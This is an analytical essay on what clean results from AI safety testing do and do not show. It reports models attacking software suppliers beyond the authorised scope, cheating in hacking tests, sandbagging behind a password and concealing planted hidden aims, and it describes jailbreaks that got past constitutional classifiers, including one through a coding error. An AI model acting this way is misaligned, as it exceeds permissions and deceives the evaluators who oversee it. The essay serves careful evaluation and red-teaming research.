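Sharma's team at Anthropic put two classifiers around Claude 3.5 Sonnet. One checked what the user typed, and the other checked the model's reply as it appeared. Through HackerOne, they invited 405 of 800 applicants, including professors, experienced red-teamers and newcomers, to attack this prototype. They estimate that 183 were active, meaning they sent at least 15 requests and the classifiers blocked them at least three times.

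Each participant received ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and a description of the system. Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a method that got answers to all ten. An answer counted if an automated grader found that it contained at least half as much relevant detail as the answers from a model without safeguards.

After two months, none of the 113 reports had answered all ten questions, and nine had answered more than six. When the graders required as much detail as an unprotected model gives, no report answered more than five, and no participant answered more than six across all their reports. Anthropic still paid $95,000, mostly for partial successes.

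The often-quoted figure of 3,000 hours is conservative. Sharma and colleagues estimate that participants spent 4,720 hours, with a 90% interval from 3,242 to 7,417. They based this estimate on usage logs and participants' own reports, which they warn may make it too high.

A large crowd had worked hard for good money and failed, but several details limit what follows from that:

- **Refusals.** The prototype refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's public chat service. A model that refused everything would be impossible to jailbreak and useless, and this one was nearly halfway there.
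- **Grading.** The best reports mostly exploited the grader, so their answers were probably less useful than the scores suggest. On the other hand, participants earned the reward at half the detail and had little reason to push further.
- **Scope.** One report did look like a universal jailbreak. It worked because of a programming error that let some text through after the classifier had flagged it. Sharma and colleagues did not count it, since the classifier itself had worked, but an attacker would have received the text all the same.

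The rule of three also applies here, if we treat each hour as an independent trial. Testers found no universal jailbreak in 4,720 hours, which gives a 95% upper bound of about one per 1,600 hours. So the clean result was compatible with a system that a similar group would break two or three times in the next 4,000 hours.

### One universal jailbreak in a week

Anthropic then built an improved version that refused only 0.38 percentage points more of ordinary traffic than the unguarded model did. It blocked more than 95% of 10,000 machine-written attacks. On 3 February 2025, the company invited the public to attack a guarded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, apparently using the improved classifiers. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), the announcement to which the company later added the results, allows a comparison with the first test:

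| | Prototype test | Public demonstration |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | 10, on four kinds of weapon | 8, on chemical weapons |
| Universal jailbreak | One method, detailed answers to all 10 | One method, detailed answers to all 8 |
| People | 183 active, by invitation | 339, open to the public |
| Duration | Two months | Seven days |
| Estimated hours | 4,720 | 3,700 |
| Top reward | $15,000 | $20,000, announced on the third day |
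| Total paid | $95,000 | $55,000 |
| Feedback | Usually one retry after grading | Automatic grading during the attack |
| Universal jailbreaks found | 0 | 1, and 1 borderline |

Nobody passed all eight levels in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two. Anthropic judged that one of them, a team of two, had a universal jailbreak. Another had a borderline case that needed substantial changes for some of the questions, and the other two used methods that were not general enough to qualify.

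Anthropic may have weakened the prototype to make it usable, but the counts are weak evidence that the prototype was the stronger system. If testers found universal jailbreaks on average once every 3,700 hours against both systems, the first test would still have had a 28% chance of finding none. The two tests also differed in their questions, testers and feedback, and any of these could explain the difference in results.

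Anthropic argues that the demonstration was easier than a real attack. A criminal would have no grader to confirm that an answer was right. The company would also normally investigate suspicious users and update its classifiers, but it left the classifiers unchanged that week. Both points are fair, though a criminal could continue past seven days.

The demonstration also shows how much a clean result can depend on who takes part. The figure of 339 counts people who passed the first level, so it apparently excludes those who failed it. If Anthropic had invited only 50 of the 339, chosen at random, it would have had an 85% chance of leaving out the team that found the universal jailbreak and a 53% chance of leaving out all four who passed every level.

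### The systems that came after

In May 2025, Anthropic (2025) again invited testers, offering up to $25,000 for a universal jailbreak of an updated system. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) report the results of four rounds of such testing in *Constitutional Classifiers++*. They call an attack high-risk if it gets the model to answer more than five of eight questions with at least half the detail an unprotected model gives.

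| System | Requests from red-teamers | High-risk attacks | Per million requests | Attacks that answered all eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for request and reply | 695,000 | 13 | 18.7 | 4 |
| One classifier that reads both together | 226,000 | 2 | 8.8 | 1 |
| Two stages, a cheap check and then a costlier one | 569,000 | 5 | 8.8 | 0 |
| Two stages, with a check on the model's internal activity | 198,000 | 1 | 5.1 | 0 |

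The last system guards Claude Sonnet 4.5, and red-teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on it. It flagged only 0.05% of requests in a month-long trial on ordinary traffic, so refusing nearly everything does not explain its clean record, though it may explain the prototype's. According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, the system adds about 1% to the computation required, compared with 23.7% for the first generation.

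The last system has the best figures, but it also had the shortest test. If it were as weak as the first system in the table, a test of 198,000 requests would still have found no universal jailbreak about 32% of the time. The rounds also differed, since the researchers replaced four of the eight questions and changed the rewards after the second round.

By the same calculation, the third system looks better proven. If it had been as weak as the first, there would have been only about a 4% chance of 569,000 requests producing no universal jailbreak. But Cunningham and colleagues report in a footnote that expert red-teamers outside the bounty found universal jailbreaks for it, using automated tools and substantial effort. The calculation doesn't account for testers who work in a different way, as Vranken did on OpenVPN. The footnote concerns only the third system, but it is also a reason to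 give the last system's clean result less weight.

The result also depends on the definition used. Cunningham and colleagues define a universal jailbreak as one that consistently works on a majority of target questions, but their headline result counts only attacks that get answers to all eight questions. The one high-risk attack on the last system got answers to at least six, so it may well have met their definition.

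### Ten minutes, then seven hours

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has found a universal jailbreak in every system it has tested. It therefore has no clean results to interpret, and it reports how long its experts took to find the jailbreaks. That time is a work factor, like the hours a red team needs to reach the hospital's database.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI)'s *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, compares two leading systems released six months apart. An expert needed 10 minutes to get the first to answer forbidden questions about biological weapons, and more than seven hours for the second, about 40 times as long. AISI attributes such gains mainly to the effort companies put into their defences. Data from a public competition it ran with the company Gray Swan AI support this, since differences in the models'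 general ability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in how well they resisted attack.

Xander Davies, who works on these tests at AISI, calls the hours needed for a jailbreak a "pretty rough" measure. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) describes a model that took about five hours to jailbreak on biological weapons and about 10 minutes on other harmful subjects. A developer could therefore have a good result for biological weapons and almost no protection elsewhere. Recent models from different companies took between about 30 minutes and five hours.

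The hours also exclude earlier work. The 10-minute attack used an already public weakness, which somebody else had spent time discovering. The seven hours included inventing a new attack, but the team had about two years of practice. AISI expects a novice would need far longer to invent a similar one. Publishing the method could cut that time sharply, as with Roche's attack on Infineon's chips.

The time it takes to find an attack also depends on whose hours are counted. The red-teamer who found the high-risk attack on Anthropic's latest system took 30 hours, but all the participants together spent 1,736. Someone who hires red-teamers from that group without knowing who will succeed should expect to pay for closer to 1,736 hours.

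Davies reports that AISI's experts also found several attacks on constitutional classifiers and helped Anthropic fix the weaknesses behind them. A few hours of testing by specialists who have broken many systems may reveal more than thousands of hours by a mixed crowd. Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge that attackers typically find ways around defences that used to work.

### The same attack at 96% and 2.7%

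Researchers who compare safeguards usually report an attack success rate, the share of forbidden requests for which an attack worked. A clean result is a rate of zero, and its reliability depends on the method that produced it.

In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) tested eight attacks on three small open-weight models. One attack had a 96.0% success rate under a judge that counted any reply without a stock refusal phrase as a success, but 2.7% under an AI judge that also checked whether the reply was specific and convincing. The researchers read 50 replies from one of the models and found that 31 merely restated the request.

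An attack's reported success rate depends on the number of attempts as well as on the judge. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) examine an earlier paper that reported a success rate of 89% for its own method and 31% for a rival. The first figure came from the best of 392 replies to each request, and the second from a single reply. An attack that works 1% of the time has a 98% chance of working at least once in 392 attempts, so the comparison does not show which method is better.

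Chouldechova and colleagues also sent each forbidden request 50 times without a jailbreak, and for 83% of the requests at least one reply counted as a success. Another study, using a different judge, had reported 88% for the best of 17 jailbreak methods on the same model. Of that study's ten requests about political activities, Chouldechova and colleagues thought that answering would clearly break the developer's rules in only one case.

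Even a judge that is right equally often for two models can make one look safer than the other. In one worked example, attacks succeed half the time on both models and the judge is right 80% of the time on both. But the judge makes different kinds of mistakes on each model, so the measured success rates are 46% and 60%.

Shared sets of requests and judges, such as HarmBench, remove some of these differences, but testers must still choose which version of an attack to run. *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (2026) argues that a single success rate is incomplete because it hides how much results vary between versions. Chouldechova and colleagues accept that red-teaming is a good way to prove that a weakness exists, but they object to ranking systems or attacks by success rates that measure different things.

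### A clean test and a two-week ban

Before Anthropic launched the model Fable 5 in 2026, the US government, AISI, private firms and Anthropic's own staff spent thousands of hours in total attacking its safeguards. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) reports that no tester found a universal jailbreak, defined here as one that unlocks a wide range of abilities useful for cyberattacks.

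On 12 June, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 for all foreign nationals because of a reported jailbreak, and Anthropic disabled the model for everyone. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back worldwide after a two-week government ban*, researchers at Amazon had found a way past the safeguards. The model then identified several software flaws and wrote code to exploit one of them. Anthropic replied that weaker models could do the same.

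The jailbreak was consistent with the test result, because Anthropic had claimed only that nobody had found a universal jailbreak and it expected narrow ones to exist. Its statement, reproduced in IT-Online's *Anthropic responds to Fable 5, Mythos 5 suspension* (2026), describes the aim as making universal jailbreaks "very expensive to produce", which is a claim about how much effort an attack takes. Anyone who had read "no universal jailbreak" as "no jailbreak" would have been surprised in June. A board makes a similar mistake when it hears "came back clean" as a statement about attackers.

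### Where the comparison with penetration testing fails

If a patient can read someone else's letters by changing a number in the hospital's web address, the trick will normally work every time. But a model's replies vary by chance, as they did in Heelan's runs of o3. Nguyen and colleagues sent 50 forbidden requests to one older model without any jailbreak. Neither judge counted a success when each request was tried once, but the stricter judge counted a success for half the requests when each was tried 100 times.

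Some of those successes may be the judge's mistakes. A judge that wrongly counts 1% of harmless replies as successes has about a 63% chance of making at least one such mistake in 100 harmless replies. Even so, a clean report on a model has to include how many times the testers repeated each attempt.

Counting flaws also makes less sense for a model than for a website. The hole in the hospital's search box exposes one database, and the developers can close it without touching the rest of the site, but one universal jailbreak may get a model to answer questions on every forbidden subject it knows about. Testers can try only a handful of questions, and their results depend on which ones they try. In the first constitutional classifier test, more than 30 reports succeeded on the easiest question and only four on the hardest.

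Models and their safeguards also change more often than most of the systems that penetration testers examine. Anthropic brought Fable 5 back with a new classifier that blocks the Amazon researchers' technique more than 99% of the time, but also flags more harmless programming requests. Testers had spent their thousands of hours before the launch on the old safeguards. A developer can easily replay old attacks against each new version, but that shows only whether those attacks still work.

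## AI models that show no dangerous capability or hidden aim under test

Developers also test what a model can do with its safeguards switched off, and whether training has given it an unintended aim. In late 2026, AISI had three OpenAI models try to break into Zero Energy, a simulated company network with no deliberately planted way in. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI had predicted no model released that year would succeed. GPT-6.2 Astra got in on all 12 attempts. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that finished. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

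Sol's failures have three possible explanations:

- Sol cannot do it.
- Sol can do it, but so rarely that it did not happen in the runs AISI made.
- Sol can do it, but AISI's instructions, tools or budget did not draw it out.

If Sol succeeds only rarely, more runs will eventually show it, but repeating the same test would reveal nothing new if the set-up held Sol back. AISI would have to rule out both possibilities to establish that Sol cannot succeed. Engadget reports AISI's caution that its results show the models' minimum capabilities, not their upper limits. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists bigger budgets, better supporting software and a person steering the model among the things that might have improved the results.

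### Drawing out what a model can do

Elicitation is testers' effort to get a model to show what it can do, through prompts, tools or further training. Part of this work is finding and fixing basic problems in test runs. AISI's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* reports that a review of 6,390 test transcripts found refusals and faults in how models used their tools. A run that ends for either reason is scored as a failure, but it is little evidence that the model lacks the ability.

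Test results also depend on how much computing a model may use on a task, which most tests limit. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that raising the limit changes which tasks models can solve. According to The Decoder, raising it increased success rates across seven benchmarks by up to 25%, with newer models gaining most. Testers who keep a limit that was adequate for last year's models may therefore miss more of what this year's can do. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, on work with the security company Irregular, likewise concludes that testers need large computing budgets to see what recent models can do in hacking tasks.

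Training can reveal abilities that prompting does not. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) staged a contest to detect sandbagging, which is when a model hides part of its ability during a test. One team prepared five models, and another had to work out which ones were sandbagging. Two of the models scored below their true ability on some tests unless the prompt contained a password. The other three hid nothing but had odd habits, such as overusing double negatives, to confuse the second team.

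The investigators spent 160 person-hours reading transcripts, trying prompts and examining the models' internal activity, and classified one of the five models correctly. They missed one of the two that hid their ability and wrongly flagged all three that did not. With another 80 hours and permission to train the models, they classified two correctly, slightly fewer than the average of 2.5 expected from tossing a coin.

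The training itself worked much better than that score suggests. A single correct demonstration of the test task brought both sandbagging models up to full performance. But some of the harmless models also improved, so the investigators could not tell hidden ability from newly learned skill. A developer who only wants to know what a model can do has less need to tell them apart, and can train the model on a few correct answers, rerun the test and use the higher score.

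Taylor and colleagues recommend this kind of training, with some reservations. The demonstrations have to come from the test in question, because training on tasks where the models hid nothing did not help. A model that hides its ability for reasons of its own may also be harder to unlock than one trained to show it only when given a password.

### How many runs a rare action needs

Testers may also miss something that a model does willingly but rarely. AISI gave models a simulated hacking job and checked whether they attacked software suppliers outside the agreed scope. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), GPT-6 Astra completed such an attack in 29.2% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3% and GPT-5.5 in none. AISI had switched off the classifiers that would normally block these attacks.

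The formula for *n* clean trials shows how easily a short test would have missed these attacks. The table adds two other rates from AISI's work. The Decoder reports how often models broke the rules of AISI's hacking tests. Claude Mythos Preview broke them least often of the five models tested. The last row comes from an incident in which models under test acted against real people and organisations. AISI found unsanctioned actions in one of the 35 runs that involved Sol.

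| Behaviour | Rate | Chance that ten runs are all clean | Runs for a 95% chance of seeing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, supplier attack in simulation | 29.2% | 3% | 9 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, cheating | 7.8% | 44% | 37 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, supplier attack in simulation | 6.3% | 52% | 47 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, unsanctioned action in the incident | 2.9% | 75% | 104 |

What we can conclude from GPT-5.5's zero also depends on the number of runs. The percentages for Astra and Sol are consistent with attacks in 14 and 3 of 48 runs. If AISI also ran GPT-5.5 48 times, its true attack rate could still be as high as about 6%. The difference between three attacks and none could easily be chance, so the result would be weak evidence that GPT-5.5 behaves better than Sol.

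Rates also depend on the test. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* quotes OpenAI's finding that Sol went beyond the authorised target 48% of the time and Astra 0%. In AISI's simulation, Astra had the higher rate. Repeating OpenAI's test might never have revealed what AISI found, because its tasks may not have given Astra the same incentive. A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test, and OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra counts reasoning about grading or monitoring only when the model writes it out.

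### Forecasting from replies that were nearly harmful

Testers can't run enough conversations to see the rarest behaviour. If a model does something harmful once in 10,000 conversations, a test of 1,000 conversations has about a 90% chance of missing it, but a million users with one conversation each will see it about 100 times.

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) get more information from a clean test by measuring each request's elicitation probability, the probability that the model responds with forbidden help. Every request has some such probability, even if a single reply to it contains no forbidden help. They estimate it by sampling many replies to the same request, or by calculating how likely the model was to write a particular harmful answer.

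Most of the danger comes from the few worst requests, and a larger set is likely to include a worse one. Let *Q* be the elicitation probability that only one request in *n* reaches. Jones and colleagues found that, for large *n*,

−log *Q* ≈ *Cn*^(−*k*),

where *C* and *k* are constants that they fit to the ten highest probabilities in the test. Each tenfold increase in *n* therefore shrinks −log *Q* by the same proportion. Suppose the one-in-100 request works once in a million attempts and the one-in-1,000 request works once in 10,000. The exponent has gone from 6 to 4, a drop of a third, and the formula continues that pattern:

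| Requests | Chance that the worst request works on one attempt |
|---|---|
| 100 (measured) | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1,000 (measured) | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 (forecast) | about 1 in 460 |
| 100,000 (forecast) | about 1 in 60 |

A tester who sent each of the 1,000 requests once would almost certainly have seen nothing, yet the measured probabilities suggest that there is a request that works once in 60 attempts.

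Jones and colleagues tested a forecasting method on requests, written by another model, for instructions for making dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 requests to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts came within a factor of ten of the true value. Across their settings, the method underestimated the danger 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method.

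They also used multiple-choice questions to test whether models would choose to gain power or avoid shutdown. The forecast of the highest probability was off by 0.05 on average. The average error was 0.14 where no test prompt had made the model favour the bad option, which is the case a developer with a clean result cares about.

The method assumes that later requests resemble those in the test, but Jones and colleagues acknowledge that attackers adapt. They checked forecasts only for sets of requests up to 1,000 times as large as the test, while popular models receive billions of requests a day. The method is therefore better for judging what ordinary users will run into than what a determined attacker will find.

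### Searching a model for a planted aim

A further difficulty with hidden aims is that testers may not know what they are looking for. As with planted flaws, researchers can plant an aim themselves and measure how often testers find it. Marks and colleagues (2025) trained a model to pursue high scores in ways its developers did not intend, and to conceal this. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) recount in *AuditBench* that four teams then investigated the model without knowing its aim, and three found it.

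Three of the four teams succeeded, which gives an estimated detection probability of 75%, with a 95% interval from 19% to 99%. Narrowing that interval with human teams is slow, because a team that has learned the answer can't search the same model again.

Sheshadri and colleagues therefore used an AI model as the investigator. They prepared 56 models, each with one of 14 planted behaviours, such as flattering users or quietly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and trained them not to confess. The AI investigator questioned a model, then made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. One of the guesses was right in 35.5% of investigations with ordinary chat alone, and in 58.0% with the best tool. In that tool, a helper model writes many varied openings, and the model under investigation continues them as plain text rather than replying as an assistant.

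In one case, the hidden behaviour was scepticism towards laws regulating AI. The investigator found it in one run out of 16 by chatting and in 15 out of 16 with the best tool. If one in 16 is the true rate for chatting, the investigator would need 47 runs for a 95% chance of at least one correct answer, and someone would still have to pick that answer out of 470 guesses. Two runs with the best tool would almost certainly produce at least one correct answer.

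The tools helped much less on models that had learned their behaviour from example conversations and had gone through the stronger training against confession. The success rate on these models averaged 22.2% across the tools, and no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. Nobody knows which of the planted behaviours a naturally arising aim would resemble, so a developer can't take either 58% or 22% as the chance of finding such an aim.

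An investigator may not use a tool it is given. In two thirds of the runs where plain-text continuation was available without the helper model, the investigator never tried it. A report that lists the available tools could therefore mislead readers, just as saying that auditors "used libFuzzer" on OpenVPN could.

All 56 models in AuditBench had something to find, and the investigator had to guess each time, so AuditBench does not measure how often the investigator would wrongly flag a clean model. That could be a serious weakness, since the human investigators in Taylor's contest flagged all three of their clean models. If an investigator flags every model, its findings are little evidence that anything is wrong.

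### A trial with 153 novices

For biological weapons, developers worry more about how much a model helps an untrained person than about what it does on its own. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) measured this help in a laboratory study, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They randomly assigned 153 people with little or no laboratory experience to work with either the internet alone or the internet and the leading AI models of mid-2025. Over eight weeks, the participants attempted tasks that resemble the steps for producing a virus from its genetic sequence.

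Four of 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, the main outcome, compared with 5 of 76 without it (6.6%). The difference was not statistically significant, but this does not show that the models gave no help, since the AI group would have been ahead if two more of its members had finished.

On the main outcome, people with AI succeeded 0.79 times as often as people without it, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The data are consistent with AI lowering the success rate, having no effect or raising it substantially. If 6.6% of novices succeed without AI, the interval corresponds to a success rate of about 1.6% to 17% with it.

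Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. Because the tasks proved much harder, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Suppose someone thought beforehand that AI was equally likely to double the odds or make no difference. A non-significant result would occur 64% of the time if AI doubled the odds and about 95% of the time if it made no difference. The result should therefore lower this person's probability of a doubling from 50% to only about 40%.

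Other measures suggest that the models did help somewhat. In the AI group, 68.8% succeeded in growing cells, compared with 55.3% of the others, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 steps that Hong and colleagues tracked. Combining all five tasks, they estimate that AI multiplies the success rate on a typical task by 1.42, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62, and that there is an 85.5% probability that it helps at all. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than one planned in advance. Still, it makes a very large benefit on a typical task unlikely, which a reader could not conclude from "no significant difference" alone.

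The trial also measured only what novices could get from the models. Participants had four hours of training in using AI, and 40% of those with access never uploaded an image for a model to examine. More practice might have helped, although people who used the models more did not do noticeably better at growing cells. The results could also be different with newer models.

### How developers and testers word a null result

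A system card is a document in which a developer describes a model and its tests. The wording of a null result in a system card or an outside tester's report often determines which of the three explanations a reader assumes.

Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports the result on the hardest tasks as "neither model solved an Elite challenge". This wording stays close to what happened and doesn't cover what the models could do with more help. The challenges use real, current products with no planted flaw, so a failure could also mean that the product was secure. Failures on Zero Energy were ambiguous in the same way until the newer models got in.

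AISI similarly writes that, "to the best of our knowledge", no model cheated undetected in the hacking test results it reports. AISI needs this qualification because reviewers can't count the cheating they missed, though planted examples could help them estimate it.

A null result also needs a date and the names of the models. Computer Weekly's *AI safeguards improving, says UK government-backed body* reported in December 2025 that none of the models AISI had tested showed harmful spontaneous behaviour. The incident with Mythos 5 and Sol the following year involved newer models, so it did not make that finding false, but anyone who remembered the finding as applying to AI models in general would have been out of date.

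In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it "cannot rule out" critical hacking abilities in Astra, then paused internal work with the model that did not yet meet stricter security requirements. If a developer may release a model because tests "found no evidence" of a dangerous ability, weak elicitation makes release easier. A developer that must first be able to rule the ability out has a reason to pay for better testing, because weak elicitation makes release harder.
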